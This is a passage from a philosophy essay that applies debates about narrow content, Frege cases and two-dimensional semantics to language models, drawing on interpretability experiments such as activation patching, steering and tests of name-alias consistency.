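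Crawford agrees with Fodor that psychologists should group the twins together, but his reason is that people react to how a liquid looks, not that the twins' brains match. A thirsty person who believes that the liquid in front of her is called "water" will normally drink it, whether it is H2O or XYZ, and this generalization covers strangers as well as duplicates. If he is right, the twins' similarity gives us no reason to look for a kind of content determined by their internal structure alone.

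### Interventions on networks

For networks, the premise about causal powers is almost exactly true, at least if we describe their outputs as strings. Two networks with the same weights compute the same probabilities from the same tokens, apart from rounding, whichever texts they learned from. Training affects the output only through the weights. To explain why a model completed a sentence as it did, researchers can therefore look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce the answer, and test their explanation by intervening.

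In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and sees how the output changes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that makes the method easier to follow, which psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether they show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" for a pair of matching shapes and a pair of matching faces, and also for a pair of different shapes and a pair of different faces. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, but pigeons have not.

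A small network, adapted from one in their paper, does it with four inputs. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square, and let $x_3$ and $x_4$ be 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. The first layer has four ReLU units:

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3).$$

The sum $d_1=h_1+h_2$ is 0 when the shapes match and 1 when they differ, and $d_2=h_3+h_4$ does the same for the faces. The remaining layers compute

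$$y=\max\big(0,\ |d_1-d_2|-0.99\,(d_1+d_2)\big),$$

where zero counts as "yes" and anything above zero as "no". For the patch, we run the network on different shapes with matching faces, then replace $h_3$ and $h_4$ with their values from a run on matching shapes with different faces.

| Run | Inputs | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different shapes, two smiles | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
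| Two diamonds, different faces | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| First run, with $h_3$ and $h_4$ from the second | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

Neither original run gave "yes", but the patched run did, as one would expect if $h_3$ and $h_4$ carry the verdict on the faces. In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues found the same causal structure in a network that had learned this task by ordinary training, but no grouping of its individual units revealed it. They first had to rotate the space of a layer's activations, so that each verdict corresponded to directions combining many units.

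The finding about GPT-J and the Eiffel Tower also came from patching. As Chalmers explains, Meng and colleagues corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations at various places to see which brought the answer back. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, and trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of the board from the network's activations. When researchers changed an activation pattern so that a probe classified the tile on e4 as white instead of black, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

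Steering strengthens or weakens a direction in the activations while the model runs. In a well-known 2024 demonstration, researchers re-encoded the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet with an auxiliary network of 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at any time. One unit responded especially to passages and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified the corresponding activity, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. Beckmann and Butlin's 2026 edit of Qwen's cache, which changed all ten of the model's answers about who it was, likewise changed the output by changing something inside the network.

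### Vectors without meanings

The experiments are compatible with the view that the altered states had narrow contents which explained the outputs. But they are equally compatible with Stich's 1983 view that a science of the mind should identify mental states by their syntax and causal relations, and should not mention meaning. Stich was puzzled that Fodor resisted this, since Fodor held that mental processes are computations and that only the form of a representation determines which operations apply to it. Yet Fodor also wanted psychological laws to mention content. In the table above, the last answer follows by arithmetic from the numbers 1, 0, 1, 0, whether or not we say that the third number means "the faces differ".

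Chalmers defends content by arguing that a purely algorithmic explanation may miss generalizations and leave out the system's reasons. This is a fair objection to listing every activation, because two networks can solve a task in the same way with very different activations. But Stich can reply that we can describe what the networks have in common with a diagram of variables and their effects on one another, without saying what any variable stands for.

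Researchers usually label activations by reference to things outside the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that the word "feature" sometimes refers to a representation's vehicle, the internal pattern that has causal effects, and sometimes to its content, the thing in the world it represents. Steering shows that a vehicle affects the model's output. The researchers called their vehicle "the Golden Gate Bridge" because of the texts and images that activated it, and because readers know which bridge the resulting words refer to. If a duplicate of Claude had learned from the writings of a twin San Francisco, amplifying the same direction would have produced the same words, but the people there would have named the direction after their own bridge. Even on Earth the label is approximate, since other bridges can also activate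 the feature.

Geiger and colleagues get from causes to content using causal abstraction, which relates a network to a simpler model of what it computes. The simpler model for the matching task has one variable for "the shapes match", one for "the faces match" and one for the answer. It is an abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding results. The patch in the table tests one such intervention. On this account, $h_3$ and $h_4$ together represent whether the faces match because they play the role of the "the faces match" variable, in that they carry this information and the network uses it to answer. They can also be wrong, as in the patched run, where both faces are smiling but $h_3$ and $h_4$ have the values that normally go with different faces.

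Attributing error to a state goes beyond Stich's view, but Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents and set aside how they get them. A variation on the example shows why this matters. Suppose a second network has identical weights, but its detectors for $x_2$ and $x_4$ are reversed, so that a 1 stands for a square at $x_2$ and a frown at $x_4$. The inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 now come from two diamonds, a smile and a frown, and the network correctly answers "no". It is right in every other case as well, because the change turns "same" into "different" for both pairs at once. The two networks can go through exactly the same activations, and both solve the task perfectly. Yet when $h_3$ and $h_4$ are both zero, the faces match for one network and differ for the other.

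An internalist can count the detectors as part of the system, as one might count a language model's tokenizer, but then the weights alone don't fix the content. The causal structure doesn't fix it either, unless the pattern inside the network can also determine what the inputs stand for, which is a separate proposal.

The causal structure may not even determine which algorithm a network is running. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 about networks that solve a task, are large enough and lose almost no information between layers. If any redescription of such a network's activations is allowed, then every algorithm for the task that would fit in the network counts as an abstraction of it. Sutter and colleagues knew that these redescriptions existed, but had great difficulty finding them in practice because they are so convoluted. Most interpretability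 researchers allow only linear redescriptions, such as the rotation in the matching task, but the mathematics of causation doesn't require this restriction.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the convoluted cases are implementations in a minimal sense, but think they lack explanatory value. A good account of how a child compares faces should also predict how she will compare arrows, which an account that fits only the cases already observed will not do. They conclude that the causal roles of a system's states are not enough to explain behavior nobody has yet observed, and that how the system learns also matters. An internalist can accept part of this, because a network's weights determine its responses to new inputs, so duplicates will respond in the same way. But how a network would change with further training also depends on the training procedure and the new data, which are not part of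 a copy of the weights.

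## Different names for the same thing: Frege cases in people and language models

Fodor's argument compared two internally identical thinkers. The second main argument for narrow content needs only one thinker, who thinks of one thing in two ways without knowing that it is the same thing. Philosophers call this a Frege case, after the German logician Gottlob Frege. Greek astronomers called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus, and both were the planet Venus. If a name contributed only the thing it names, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be no more informative than "Hesperus is Hesperus", yet somebody had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Frege concluded in 1892 that an expression has a sense as well as a reference, which is the thing it stands for. The sense contains a mode of presentation, the way someone using the expression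 thinks of that thing.

### Pierre's two beliefs

The argument from rationality usually starts with a story in Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a famous city called Londres and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, where he picks up English from his neighbors without translating. He learns to call the city "London" and says "London is not pretty". He never takes back the French sentence, because he assumes it is about a different city.

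If people believe what they sincerely say, and a good translation preserves what they believe, then Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty. But Pierre may be a leading logician who would never knowingly accept a contradiction. Logic can't help him, because he doesn't know that Londres is London. Kripke offered no solution and insisted only that any account of belief must deal with the puzzle.

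The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a solution that uses narrow content. Pierre has reasoned perfectly well, but he looks irrational if we go by broad content, because his two beliefs are about the same city and contradict each other. We must therefore judge his rationality by another kind of content, and it is natural to suppose that his beliefs have different narrow contents, which are consistent.

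Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, describes a possible world that fits everything Pierre believes. In that world, the people of Bristol have made their city beautiful and renamed it after a Sir Ogdred Londer, and the French call it Londres. London has decayed into slums, and nobody mentions the city to Pierre until he moves there. Since Pierre's beliefs are all true in this world but London is ugly, the content of the belief he expresses with "Londres est jolie" can't be that London is pretty.

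Lewis then poses a dilemma. If content depends partly on how a believer is related to the outside world, we have no reason to expect a logician to notice every contradiction among his beliefs, since part of what makes them contradictory may lie outside him, and the puzzle disappears. But anyone who insists that Pierre is consistent has already accepted that content is in the head. The argument assumes that a careful thinker can tell by reflection alone whether his beliefs contradict one another, which an externalist can deny.

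*Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* mentions a popular reply of this sort, that people sometimes do hold contradictory beliefs. Its defenders still have to explain why Pierre's contradiction is innocent when others are not. He was no more careless than his French friends, who had the same evidence that Londres was pretty. The obvious explanation is that he thinks of London in two ways, so they need modes of presentation too, even if they don't count them as content.

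Robert Stalnaker raised a different objection in 1990, while criticizing Loar. He agrees that we must distinguish the world according to Pierre from what our own sentences about London express. But he denies that the world according to Pierre must be narrow, since he doesn't think belief states are "any less causally and socially infected than the language in which beliefs are ascribed". Roughly, Pierre believes that the city people told him about in France is pretty and that the city he lives in is not. These beliefs are consistent, so he isn't being irrational. But this description of them isn't narrow, because "France" names a particular country, and a duplicate of Pierre on Twin Earth would be thinking of a different one.

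Lewis has a version of the story in which there is nothing to refer to. Pierre hears in France that Père Noël brings presents to all children, and in England that Father Christmas brings them only to good children, and he concludes that good children get double shares. The two ways of thinking can't differ by being about different people, since neither man exists. They might still differ because one comes from a French tradition and the other from an English one, which is the kind of social influence Stalnaker has in mind. Frege cases show that we need something finer than reference to explain how people reason, and it takes a further argument to show that this is narrow content. (Fodor eventually set such cases aside as rare, while Chalmers identifies modes of presentation with his epistemic intensions.)

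### What a mode of presentation could be in a model

McGinn points out in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)* that Pierre could have formed both beliefs by reading one book in French and another in English, so his travels aren't essential to the puzzle. A language model's training text contains many such books, but it also contains dictionaries that equate "Londres" with "London". A model is therefore more likely to miss an identity that few texts mention than to miss this one.

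At least four things in a model might serve as a mode of presentation, and experiments could distinguish them:

| Candidate | Two names present a thing in the same way if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Token string | they are the same sequence of tokens | Change only the punctuation of a name and see whether the answers change |
| Activation vector | they produce nearly the same vector | Check whether names with closer vectors share more answers |
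| Shared feature | they activate one feature specific to the thing | Alter the feature and ask about the thing under both names |
| Inferential role | the model draws the same conclusions with either | Teach a fact under one name and ask for its consequences under the other |

Counting ways of thinking by strings gives too many, because "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee" would count as two ways of thinking of the novelist. It can also give too few, because someone can think of one person in two ways under the same name. In another of Kripke's examples, a man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and doesn't realize they are the same person.

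Attention makes a word's activation vector depend on the surrounding text, so a name would have a new mode of presentation in almost every sentence unless we ignored small differences. It is unclear which differences count as small. Poernomo (2026), in *A Type Theory of Sense*, had GPT-3.5 continue the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset", and used another model to turn four of the continuations into vectors. With a distance cutoff of 0.40, all four counted as different. At 0.60 they formed two groups, one about financial banks and one about riverbanks, and at 0.70 they formed a single group. These vectors represented whole continuations, but the same problem arises for names. If nothing about how the model uses its vectors gives us a reason to prefer one cutoff, the number of senses depends on which cutoff the experimenter chooses.

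A feature shared by several names avoids this problem. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) notes that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude responds to descriptions of the bridge in English and other languages. Names and descriptions can also share information. *Before the Word* (2026) reports that after small models read a functional description of an object, their internal state predicted the object's name, and patching that state into a naming prompt affected the answer. The effect was weak when the patch covered a single position halfway through the network. But a feature that responds to every name for a thing seems closer to Frege's reference than to his sense, since an astronomer who knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus can still think of Venus in two ways.

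Paperno also describes features that separate individuals within one text. After reading "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo", a model's activations link Alice to Paris and Bob to Tokyo through abstract identifiers that are neither words nor positions in the sentence. If an experimenter swaps the identifiers, the model answers that Alice is in Tokyo. These identifiers resemble François Recanati's "mental files", which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers as a way to understand how an AI system represents individuals. On Recanati's theory, a thinker keeps a file for each name and gathers information in it. Pierre has two files for London, which can explain why he is not irrational. The theory can do this without giving either file a narrow content, because external relations determine what a file refers to.

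Inferential role comes closest to Frege's purpose, since he introduced senses partly to explain why an identity statement can be informative. Its drawback is that two names can share some inferences and not others. Suppose that an edit to a model's weights changes its answers about "cheese" but not its answers about "fromage". The words then have different roles, at least for the edited fact. But the model might still translate "cheese" as "fromage" every time, so the difference wouldn't show that it lacked the information that the two words name the same thing. The edit might have affected only a connection that starts from the English word, much as editing GPT-J's answers about the Eiffel Tower didn't change its answers about towers in Rome.

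All four candidates are the same in networks with identical weights and inputs, so such duplicates share their modes of presentation on any of these views. Stalnaker's objection still applies, because internal states can differ without representing the world differently.

### Answers that change with the name

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, based a test of GPT-3.5 on Frege's distinction. They asked the model a question, had it translate or paraphrase the question, and then asked it the new version. Because the model wrote the new version itself, it should have treated the two as having the same meaning. They counted matching answers as consistent even if both were wrong, as when the model gave Marrakesh as Morocco's capital in both English and German. Across five languages, GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent, even about simple facts. The model is now old. The test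 also changes the whole question, so inconsistent answers may not come from how the model handles a name.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, changed only the name in each pair of questions. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the page for *The New York Times*. In a first trial on 14,489 pairs, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of them. When it answered correctly under the main name, it failed under the alternative about 40% of the time.

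They then tested 13 models on 15,888 pairs. Answers were most consistent across differences of spelling and least consistent across aliases and abbreviations, which counts against treating each token string as a separate mode of presentation. Larger models in several families did better, but none was perfectly consistent. The main name didn't always produce the better answer. Pythia-12B wrongly answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered that Pepillo II, the same man, played soccer.

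What a model learns about a person under one name seems to help it answer questions that use another. Nishida and colleagues counted how often names occurred in the training text of some of the models. Accuracy under a name tended to rise with the number of times the text mentioned the person under any name, even after they controlled for how often the name in the question appeared. For Pythia-12B, the correlation was only 0.14.

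A wrong answer about one of two names isn't enough for a Frege case. The French DJ David Guetta also records as Jack Back, and Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" and Jack Back's as "actor". These answers don't show that the model has two ways of thinking of one man, as Pierre has of one city, because "actor" may simply be its default answer for any unfamiliar name. It also answered "actor" for "Stan Covaleski", a misspelling of the name of the baseball player Stan Coveleski. Pierre has plenty of information about London under both names, whereas a model with no information about "Jack Back" has only one way of thinking of Guetta.

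A model may also answer wrongly because of how the question is worded. To allow for this, *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested models on 111 unusual names for household objects, using five prompts for each. It counted a name as unknown to a model only if the model got it wrong with all five. Models with at least 7 billion parameters failed all five prompts for only a small fraction of the names, such as "range eye" for a stove burner.

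### Facts that work in one direction

A model may also learn an identity in one direction and be unable to use it in the other. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models they had trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't supply A when the question started from B, a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, a model that has learned that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" may be unable to give her name when asked who directed it.

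*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that exchanging A and B doesn't always produce a statement that follows from the original. It does when the statement is an identity. If Jack Back is David Guetta, then David Guetta is Jack Back. Yet a model trained only on "Jack Back is David Guetta" might correctly identify Jack Back but fail to give Guetta's other name.

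The reversal curse persists in models trained to predict the next token. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on most facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and on the rest in only one direction. After ordinary next-token training, the models scored close to 0% on the missing reversals. Training models to fill in hidden parts of the text worked better. On fictional celebrities, Gemma-3 4B reached 45.0% with this method, and a BERT model, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, reached 86.4%. Both fell back to 0% when training never required them to predict the entity that the reversed question asked for.

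Even the successful models don't seem to have learned a single fact usable in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, although a nonlinear connection between them remains possible.

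This differs from Pierre's problem, because if someone told him that Londres is London, he could use the information in either direction. Language models also use information in the prompt much more flexibly than what they learned in training. An instance that reads "Jack Back is David Guetta" may therefore be able to use the identity in both directions in its temporary states, even though its weights support only one.

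### Missing identities and unused ones

When a model denies that two names belong to one person, it may not have learned that they do, or it may have learned this but failed to use it. Suppose we ask Pythia whether David Guetta and Jack Back are the same person, and subtract its score for "no" from its score for "yes". It answers "yes" if the difference is above zero. As an invented example, let the difference be −1 for Guetta and Back, and −4 for Guetta and some other DJ. The model answers "no" both times, but the difference is higher for the true pair, so adding 2 to every difference would make both answers correct. If both differences were −4, adding the same number to each couldn't make both answers correct.

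Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, found this pattern in a real model. They collected 601 pairs of names, each pair for one person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. They wrote each pair in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of these pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected more than 98% of pairs that named different people in both scripts. It reliably recognized 201 of the true pairs in Latin letters but not in Devanagari.

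These answers alone don't show whether the model lacked the identity in Devanagari or had it and didn't use it, since it might not have connected the unfamiliar spellings with the people at all. Gopal and colleagues looked at the model's scores to find out. They averaged accuracy on true and false pairs, so that guessing would give 50%. The model's own answers reached 52.5%, but adding one constant, chosen using other pairs, to every score raised this to 87.9%. A probe trained only on activations from Latin spellings reached 92.5% on the Devanagari ones. So for most pairs, the model had computed something that distinguished true from false but still answered "no".

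The probe may be detecting something other than whether two names refer to the same thing. A simple classifier that used only spelling similarity reached 93.3%. When Gopal and colleagues rebuilt the false pairs so that their names were about as similarly spelled as those in the true pairs, the classifier fell to 79.6%, but the probe fell only to 90.8%. The activations therefore carry more information than those measures of spelling, although Gopal and colleagues accept that familiarity or subtler spelling patterns may explain part of the difference.

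They also patched activations from runs with Latin spellings into runs with Devanagari ones, across several middle layers. This changed the model's answer from "no" to "yes" for half of 12 true pairs with Marathi questions and 71% of 24 with English questions, while the model still answered "no" to the false pairs. As a control, they patched in activations from a different person's names. The right person's activations worked better than these in Marathi, but not clearly better in Hindi or English. Much of the effect may therefore be a general push toward "yes", and only the Marathi result suggests that the patched activations carry information about the particular person.

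The same methods could settle the case of Guetta and Back. If Pythia gets everything about Jack Back wrong, however we word the question, it probably just hasn't learned the name. In a true Frege case, it would have stored different facts under each name, those facts wouldn't carry over from one name to the other, and neither its scores nor its activations would link Back to Guetta more closely than to other musicians. If they did link the two names but the model still answered "actor", it would have stored the identity and failed to use it. Stating in the prompt that Back is Guetta wouldn't distinguish between these last two possibilities, because the sentence could either supply a missing identity or lead the model to use a stored one.

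Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether pairs of names referred to the same thing. It accepted 33.4% of the true pairs and rejected 71.1% of the false ones, an average of 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen's raw answers in Devanagari were just as poor, but its scores contained far more information. Nishida and colleagues didn't examine Pythia's internal states, so Pythia could either lack most of these identities or have them and fail to use them.

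## Narrow content as a function from contexts to truth conditions

The argument from causal powers and the Frege cases give reasons to believe in narrow content, but they leave open what it is. Stephen White in 1982 and Fodor in 1987 started from the work it has to do. Oscar and his twin are supposed to share it, and it is supposed to give Oscar a belief about H2O on Earth and his twin a belief about XYZ on Twin Earth. So it has to take us from a context, meaning a thinker's surroundings and history, to a broad content. Anything that pairs each input with exactly one output is a function in the mathematical sense, and White and Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function of this kind:

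$$N(\text{context}) = \text{broad content}.$$

For the belief that both men express with "water is wet", N(Earth) is that H2O is wet, and N(Twin Earth) is that XYZ is wet. Each of these broad contents has truth conditions, so N also maps contexts to truth conditions. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, explains that Fodor sometimes pictured narrow content as ordinary content minus the conditions that "anchor" it to particular surroundings. But Fodor warned against taking this picture too literally and preferred to speak of a function. Two thoughts have the same narrow content only if their truth conditions match in every context.

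### Where a concept was learned and where it is used

David Kaplan's theory of the word "I" is a helpful model. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so "I am thirsty" is about Oscar when Oscar says it and about his twin when his twin says it. Both men follow the same rule, which Kaplan called the word's character. He defined character as a function from the context in which someone uses a word to the word's content in that context. White and Fodor treat the concept of water similarly, except that the liquid, rather than the speaker, varies with the context.

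The thinker's present surroundings are not enough to determine the liquid, though. If we moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H2O the next morning, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he would probably mistake XYZ for it. White therefore used two contexts, one in which the thinker acquired the concept and one in which the thought occurs. His function, which he called "partial character", takes the context of acquisition and returns a second function, from contexts of occurrence to broad contents:

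$$N(\text{acquisition})(\text{occurrence}) = \text{broad content}.$$

Suppose that Oscar, just after moving from Earth to Twin Earth, looks at a glass and thinks "there is water in this glass". His thought concerns H2O because he acquired his concept of water on Earth, and it concerns the Twin Earth glass because that is the one in front of him. Its broad content is that the Twin Earth glass contains H2O, which is false. Fodor gets the same result with a function of one argument, because he includes both the thinker's present surroundings and the history of the concept in the context.

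### Training, deployment and prompt

A language model needs at least three arguments:

$$N(\text{training}, \text{deployment}, \text{prompt}) = \text{broad content}.$$

The training context includes the people who wrote the training text and the things they wrote about. The deployment context includes the model's current users and their surroundings. The prompt is the sequence of tokens the model receives.

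The prompt differs from the other two because it changes the activations. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the example of "bank", whose vector in a transformer depends on whether the text is about rivers or money. A standing state in the weights can therefore contribute to different contents on different occasions, and the prompt is part of its context. A passing state forms after the prompt has had its effect, so the only facts about the prompt left in its context are who typed it and what that person was talking about.

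The twin networks described earlier have the same weights because they learned from identical libraries on Earth and Twin Earth. We now assume that people on either planet can use a copy from either planet. One prompt is "The lake is full of water." Another is "In this code, 'water' stands for the number seven. Two plus water is", and we assume the model follows the code. The table shows what the model's "water" state represents in each case. The ordinary prompt has two columns because externalists can disagree about whether the writers of the training text or the present users determine what the model's states are about.

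| Trained on texts from | Used on | Ordinary prompt, if training decides | Ordinary prompt, if present use decides | Code prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Earth | H2O | H2O | seven |
| Earth | Twin Earth | H2O | XYZ | seven |
| Twin Earth | Earth | XYZ | H2O | seven |
| Twin Earth | Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ | seven |

The activations for a given prompt are the same in all four rows. If training determines what a state represents, a copy trained on Earth but used on Twin Earth is like Oscar on the morning after his move. Its "water" state represents H2O, although its users take its answers to be about XYZ.

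Burge has argued that if a person in Oscar's position drank and talked about XYZ for years, his thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ without his noticing any change. It is unclear whether a model could undergo a similar shift, since its weights stay fixed during use and it never comes into contact with the liquid. If years of conversation with people on Twin Earth could be enough to cause the shift, the deployment context would have to include how long the model had been in service.

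Two people who agree about the weights and every fact of the model's history could therefore still write down different functions N if they accept different theories of broad content.

### The function a network computes

A network with weights *w* also computes a function, which is easy to confuse with N:

$$f_w(\text{prompt}) = \text{activations}.$$

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* defines a physical system that computes addition as one whose physical states can be mapped to numbers so that going into the states for any two numbers causes it to go into the state for their sum. A computer running a model satisfies a much longer condition of the same kind. Anyone with the weights can find the value of $f_w$ for a given prompt by running the model. But nobody can find N that way, because the network doesn't receive its training history or its users' planet as an input, and its output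 is a list of numbers, not a truth condition.

Fodor's reason for thinking that duplicates nevertheless share N, which Stich quotes, is that only a miracle could make them differ. Since Fodor and his twin are neurologically identical, Fodor's thoughts would be about XYZ in his twin's context if and only if his twin's are. We can make the reasoning explicit. Let B be the correct theory of broad content, whatever it turns out to be. If broad content depends only on a system's internal state *s* and its context, then B assigns a content to each pair of a state and a context. Keeping *s* the same and varying only the context leaves a function of the context alone:

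$$N_s(\text{context}) = B(s, \text{context}).$$

Duplicates have the same *s*, so they have the same $N_s$. A network's weights and prompt together therefore determine a function from the remaining context to content.

However, the same reasoning applies to the word "water" printed on a card. The ink stands for H2O on Earth, for XYZ on Twin Earth, and for dogs in a community that used this string of letters as its word for dogs. The shape of the ink also fixes a function from contexts to contents, yet we would not conclude that the ink has a meaning of its own. To show that a network is different, one would have to show that its weights rule out some contents, for example that no history could have made its "water" state represent dogs. That may be true, but White's and Fodor's definition gives no reason to think so.

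Even someone who knew $f_w$ completely and had a consistent interpretation of every vector might not know which contents the states would have in other contexts. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, assign an object to each vector that represents something and a property to each position in the vector, and work out how these properties change as the network transforms the vector. If a vector refers to a lake and its third position stands for depth, the number in that position is the lake's value for depth. But they describe the underlying mathematics as "semantic-free", and point out that their assignments don't explain why a position stands for one property and not another, or what makes the vector refer to that lake.

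### Putting it into words

Fodor suspected that his account bothers people mostly because nobody can say what a narrow content is. The thought that Oscar and his twin share can't be that water is wet, because the twin doesn't think that, and it can't be that XYZ is wet, because Oscar doesn't. Any English sentence we might use to express the shared thought has a broad content of its own. Fodor answered that we can "sneak up on" the shared content by mentioning the sentence "Water is wet" without using it to say anything about water.

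Stich, a critic of narrow content, thinks that Fodor could have given a better answer. He labels narrow contents by putting sentences in brackets. A state has the narrow content [water is wet] if it has the broad content that water is wet, or if it is the matching state in a duplicate of someone whose state has that broad content. Oscar and his twin therefore both believe [water is wet]. A single belief can have two labels, which Stich does not consider a problem. For example, if people in the north of a country make their pots of molybdenum and call it "aluminum", a northerner and his southern duplicate both believe [pots are typically made of aluminum] and [pots are typically made of molybdenum].

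The labels group too many states together. Every belief that water is wet gets the same label, whether it belongs to Oscar or to an expert chemist. In Stich's example, he and Helen Keller each learn from a trusted informant that there is a fat cat in the room. They then both believe [there is a fat cat in the room], although many sights and sounds would have led only him to that belief. Similarly, a small model trained only on children's stories and a large one trained on chemistry textbooks would share a label for "water is wet", even if only the large one could draw conclusions about hydrogen.

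Kenneth Taylor replied to Stich that this is a fault of the labels, not of Fodor's functions. Keller's thought and Stich's may have different broad contents in some context, and if so, they have different narrow contents by Fodor's definition. Stich answered that he isn't at all clear what a context is. Taylor's reply seems right, but we still lack a notation for Fodor's functions, because the brackets don't distinguish functions that agree about Earth.

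### Truth, and too many functions

A narrow content of this kind is not true or false by itself. If Oscar and his twin both think "Lake Superior is full of water" and the lake is full of XYZ, Oscar's thought is false and his twin's is true, yet the two thoughts have the same narrow content (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Block (1998), in *Holism*, concludes that what he and his twin share is neither true nor false, because "Water contains hydrogen" is true when he says it and false when his twin does.

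One can reply that Kaplan's rule for "I" isn't true or false either, yet it is still part of what "I" means. That is fair if we only want a component of meaning. But a belief's content is supposed to give it truth conditions, and N gives it none until we add a context. So in the log of a model's beliefs that Chalmers has proposed, an entry that recorded only N could not show that the model was mistaken about the lake, however much the reader knew about the lake.

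The definition also allows functions that nobody would want. For example, one function sends Earth to the content that H2O is wet, Twin Earth to the content that XYZ is wet, and every other planet to the content that dogs have fur. It gives the right answers for Oscar and his twin, and it is as much a function from contexts to contents as any other. The encyclopedia suggests that we are interested only in functions that a human mind could implement, and therefore perhaps in the algorithm rather than the function. This suggestion is less helpful for a network, because the complete algorithm, which engineers already have, computes $f_w$ rather than a function from contexts to contents. The theory of broad content, B, can rule out the function about dogs, but then B determines which function we choose, and the weights contribute only the state to which we apply B.

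### The diagonal proposition

Robert Stalnaker devised a way to get truth conditions out of such a function, though he did so for a different purpose, his theory of assertion. *Background to two-dimensionalism* (Speaks 2009) lists that theory among the early applications of Kaplan's distinction between character and content.

The encyclopedia illustrates this function with Oscar looking at a beaker of clear liquid and thinking "that beaker contains water". Here Earth and Twin Earth are two ways our own planet might have been, rather than two planets. A context is a complete possible world with one person and one time marked in it. In context 1, Oscar acquired his concept of water from XYZ, and the beaker contains XYZ. In context 2, he acquired it from H2O, and the beaker contains H2O. In context 3, he acquired it from H2O, but the beaker contains sulfuric acid. Each row of the table gives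 the truth conditions Oscar's thought has if it occurs in that context, and each column is a world in which we can evaluate the thought.

| | World 1: XYZ in the beaker | World 2: H2O in the beaker | World 3: sulfuric acid in the beaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1: concept from XYZ | **true** | false | false |
| Context 2: concept from H2O | false | **true** | false |
| Context 3: concept from H2O | false | true | **false** |

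The whole table is part of the function N. The diagonal proposition consists of the entries in bold, where we evaluate the thought in the world in which it occurs. It is true in worlds 1 and 2 and false in world 3. Roughly, it is the proposition that the beaker contains the kind of liquid from which Oscar got his concept of water. Oscar knows no chemistry, so he can't tell which row describes his own thought. But his internal state determines the diagonal proposition, which has truth conditions and is the same for his twin.

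For a network, the rows would differ in which liquid the writers of the training text called "water", and the columns would differ in what the user's beaker contains. The diagonal for "The beaker contains water" is true if the beaker contains whatever those writers called "water". An interpreter could log this condition without knowing the liquid's chemistry, much as Chalmers suggested logging a description like "the clear liquid around here".

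According to the encyclopedia, it isn't clear that anyone has proposed the diagonal as an account of narrow content, although Stalnaker suggested it as a reading of Loar, and some critics have read Chalmers that way. Uriah Kriegel objects that the diagonal gives truth conditions to whole thoughts but doesn't explain how their parts are connected to things and properties. This limitation matters for models because many of the states researchers have identified, such as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, correspond to a name or predicate rather than a sentence.

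Stalnaker pointed out that the construction presupposes broad content. We can't specify the function until we know what the thought would represent in each context. For a model, this means we must first decide whether training or present use determines what "water" stands for.

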